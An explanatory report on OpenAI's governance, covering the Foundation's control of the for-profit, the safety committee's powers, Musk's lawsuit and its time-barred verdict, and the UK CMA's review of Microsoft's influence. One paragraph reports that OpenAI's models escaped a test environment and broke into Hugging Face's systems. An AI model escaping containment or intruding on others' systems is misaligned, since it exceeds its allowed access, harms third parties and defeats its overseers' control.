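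The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% but still controls the for-profit, because it appoints the directors and can remove them. GeekWire confused ownership with control when it described the Foundation as a minority shareholder in the company "it had once controlled". Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation holds this power through a special Class N share and would keep it even if it sold its whole 26%. Microsoft's slightly larger stake does not give it that power.

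The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, attached conditions before they agreed not to oppose the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. The most important for control are these:

- On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of it.
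- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The for-profit has to give the nonprofit the staff and resources that its mission reasonably requires.
- Within a year, a second director had to sit only on the nonprofit's board, joining Zico Kolter, the committee's chair.

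OpenAI's defenders can point to some use of these powers. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board still controls the business, and that outside investment makes the mission more likely to succeed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized".

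Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent enough to use its powers when it matters. Nine of its 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the for-profit's board. OpenAI met the deadline for a second separate director by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, which the critical website *OpenAI Report Card* called the bare minimum. Two months earlier, OpenAI had added the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", which is a fair aim, but it also means that most of the people who are supposed to check the business help to run it.

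In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she says that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders can see little of how well the company is governed.

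In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had known about earlier containment failures. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they presumably rely heavily on what the company tells them.

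If the board wanted to dismiss Altman today, it would be less exposed to Microsoft than in 2023. OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers, including Amazon under a $38 billion contract, although it has committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft. Employees could still threaten to leave. OpenAI may go public in 2027, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's rights would survive the listing.

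## How a court and regulators tested whether Microsoft's rights were control

A federal court in California, where Musk sued, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both reviewed the companies' internal documents to examine Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Nadella's remark featured in Musk's case from the start.

### How Musk used the remark

Musk first sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, but not Microsoft, in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 to develop AGI in an open-source nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. He said OpenAI broke the agreement in 2023 by keeping GPT-4's design secret and licensing the model exclusively to Microsoft.

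In the overview at the start of the complaint, Musk shortened the quotation and introduced it with his own phrase, "would not matter". In the detailed allegations, he quoted the same passage at length, including Nadella's sentence about not wanting customers to worry. His lawyers therefore gave the court the context, although anyone who read only the overview would have missed it.

Musk's reading of the longer quotation is still doubtful. He wrote that Microsoft was confident it could "completely sequester" OpenAI's research "through its substantial ownership" of the for-profit. But Nadella was talking about IP rights, which Microsoft got from its licence. Owning shares in OpenAI would not by itself have let Microsoft use the technology.

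Musk also quoted "below them, above them, around them" as evidence that Microsoft had "substantial coercive power" over the nonprofit's board. His quotation includes Nadella's list of engineering work and ends with Nadella calling Microsoft "very self-sufficient", which describes independence from OpenAI rather than power over its board.

Musk's complaint had better evidence of coercion than the interview. He alleged that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it promised in 2023, and that it could incapacitate OpenAI by withholding computing power. He also alleged that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned Toner that the directors could face claims from investors if the company failed.

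### The claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same declaration about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on.

Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

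This evidence was weak. Describing a model as an "early version" that is "still incomplete" counts as much against the claim as for it. The complaint described AGI loosely, as a machine with humanlike intelligence across a wide variety of tasks, whereas the 2019 contract required a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job, let alone most jobs.

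Musk acknowledged that the licence left the decision to the nonprofit's board, so he also had to explain why a court should make it. He argued that Altman and Microsoft had handpicked the new directors, who would have every reason to delay declaring AGI. He wrote that AGI would "always be a day away", like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*. This is a more serious argument than the one based on exam scores, because a compliant board could have made the exclusion worthless without anyone breaking the contract. But it depended on the board being compliant, and text messages that came out later show that Microsoft influenced the choice of directors but did not control it.

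Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI was also hard to reconcile with his use of Nadella's remark. If the claim was true, Microsoft had no right to its most important model, and Nadella was wrong to say that it had all the IP rights.

Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The new complaint, Musk (2024), asked for declaratory relief, a ruling on the parties' legal rights. According to the text reprinted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he wanted the court to declare that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's next models were AGI and, if the licence was valid at all, outside its scope.

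*First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) added Microsoft as a defendant in November 2024 and expanded the case from 15 counts to 26. It also added two plaintiffs, Musk's company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for Musk. Musk amended the complaint again in May 2025. By January 2026 none of the remaining claims called for a ruling on whether a model was AGI, so the trial could not settle whether GPT-4 fell outside Microsoft's licence.

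### What Musk had to prove against Microsoft

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases in April 2025, and on 15 January 2026 she decided which claims from the first phase would go to trial. Her ruling, Gonzalez Rogers (2026), *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, dismissed two of the three claims against Microsoft then before her.

The first claim was that Microsoft had interfered with a contract between Musk and OpenAI. Musk had already dropped his own claim that OpenAI broke an implied contract, and he conceded that the claim against Microsoft therefore failed too. The second claim was unjust enrichment, which required Microsoft to have received a benefit directly from Musk, but he had given his money to OpenAI and nothing directly to Microsoft.

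The third claim, aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, went to trial. The duty came from a charitable trust that Musk said he had created by donating about $38 million. Under the law Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said his donations came with no conditions.

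Musk therefore had to establish that the trust existed and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached it. He could point out that in 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its IP from the nonprofit to the for-profit. Against Microsoft he needed two more things:

- Microsoft actually knew that their conduct was a breach of duty. A vague suspicion would not be enough, though Musk could prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence.
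- Microsoft gave them substantial assistance or encouragement.

At this stage, Microsoft disputed only what it knew, and Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence for a trial. In March 2018, when Altman was planning a commercial venture, Kevin Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020 include the words "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI. According to the notes, Nadella also said that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

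The judge also cited a restructuring plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022. One of its aims was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". The plan helps Musk show what Microsoft knew, but it also implies that the nonprofit still had formal control at the time.

Microsoft also had evidence in its favour. OpenAI had assured it in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else, and apparently no witness testified that anyone had told Microsoft about duties to Musk. At summary judgment, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, so the ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably side with Musk.

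Musk did not have to prove that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because Microsoft could have been liable for knowingly funding a breach at a company it did not control. Even complete control would not have made Microsoft liable if it knew of no duty to Musk. That may be why Gonzalez Rogers did not cite the Swisher interview. The evidence she relied on was from 2015 to 2022. Nadella made his remark in November 2023, after Microsoft had agreed to all three of its main investments, so the remark could hardly have assisted a breach that those investments allegedly financed.

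### The testimony about the remark

The remark came up at the trial in May 2026, when Zilis testified that it had given her pause. She knew OpenAI's governance well, but she had left the board before the interview and had been Musk's employee and co-plaintiff. Her testimony shows that someone familiar with the arrangement found the remark worrying, but it doesn't establish what Microsoft could make OpenAI do.

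Nadella testified that he had been addressing customers and that the remark "had nothing to do with control". He said Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's IP but did not control the company.

Nadella had an obvious interest in saying this because his company was a defendant, but the transcript supports his account of the sentence about IP rights. In 2023, long before the lawsuit, he mentioned customers in the very next sentence, and he made much the same promise in his written statement on the day of the firing. The distinction he drew in court between a licence and control is also correct.

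Nadella's explanation works less well for the later passage where he gave Microsoft's rights as a reason OpenAI's governance would get fixed. He was right that he had not claimed control, but "nothing to do with control" is too strong if it covers the whole conversation.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers made the final decision. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, they found that any harm to him had occurred before the legal cutoff date. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" to support it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

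Timing had been a problem for Musk throughout. His fraud claim against OpenAI, for example, had a three-year limit, so it was too late if he had discovered the alleged fraud, or should have, before August 2021. Musk said he learned its true extent only in 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But he had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". The 2020 post fit his argument that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but it weakened his case that he had sued in time. He had also reached this view of Microsoft three years before Nadella spoke to Swisher.

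The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. Musk is therefore right that the court never ruled on the merits, so the verdict neither supports his statement that Altman and Brockman stole a charity nor clears Microsoft of having helped them.

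Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there appears to be no public report that he has filed an appeal. As of January 2026, nine other claims, most under antitrust law, remained for the second phase of the case. A losing party usually has to wait for a final judgment on every claim before appealing, so he could still appeal later if those claims are unresolved.

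### The UK regulator's decision

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023 because Microsoft might have played an important role in Altman's return. It decided on 5 March 2025 that it had no power to review the partnership, and published its reasons the following month in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to influence a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. The next, de facto control, is the ability to determine that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategic direction. The CMA can review a move from one level to a higher one, though it says there is no "bright line" between the lower two.

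Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By the time of its inquiry, the CMA could no longer review that step, so it could only consider whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. OpenAI at first told the regulator that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024, OpenAI changed its position and described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs to OpenAI's business. The published version does not name them.

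The CMA found that Microsoft had few formal governance rights. It also disclosed that the 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements did not include it. If Microsoft had kept and used the right, it would probably have heard about Altman's firing earlier.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events in November 2023. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors during the crisis. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but its role in choosing the members "was not decisive".

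The CMA found more evidence of power in the day-to-day relationship. Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI as its supplier of computing power, and OpenAI had lost some opportunities to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. At the companies' request, the CMA deleted many other details, so outsiders cannot check how strong this evidence was.

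On the other hand, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and had found new investors and computing suppliers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but lacked the power to determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

This finding describes the partnership in March 2025. Two months earlier, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply most of OpenAI's new computing capacity, and the CMA said that recent changes of this kind had influenced its decision. *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, also notes that material aspects of the partnership changed during the 15-month inquiry. Microsoft's influence was therefore probably greater when Nadella gave his interview than when the regulator ruled, although the finding about the November events applies directly to 2023.

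The European Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. EU merger law has no equivalent of material influence, so the Commission did not have to say how much influence Microsoft had short of control.

In a separate lawsuit, ChatGPT users said Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

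The CMA asked whether Microsoft's power over OpenAI's commercial policy had increased, because an increase could have harmed competition. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable purpose with Microsoft's knowing help. They could have done that while making every commercial decision themselves, so the CMA's decision would not have settled his claim even if the jury had reached the merits.

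The CMA also did not examine who would control AGI. It noted that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue, and listed the AGI exclusion among the licence's terms. It did not consider whether the nonprofit's board could have enforced the exclusion against Microsoft.
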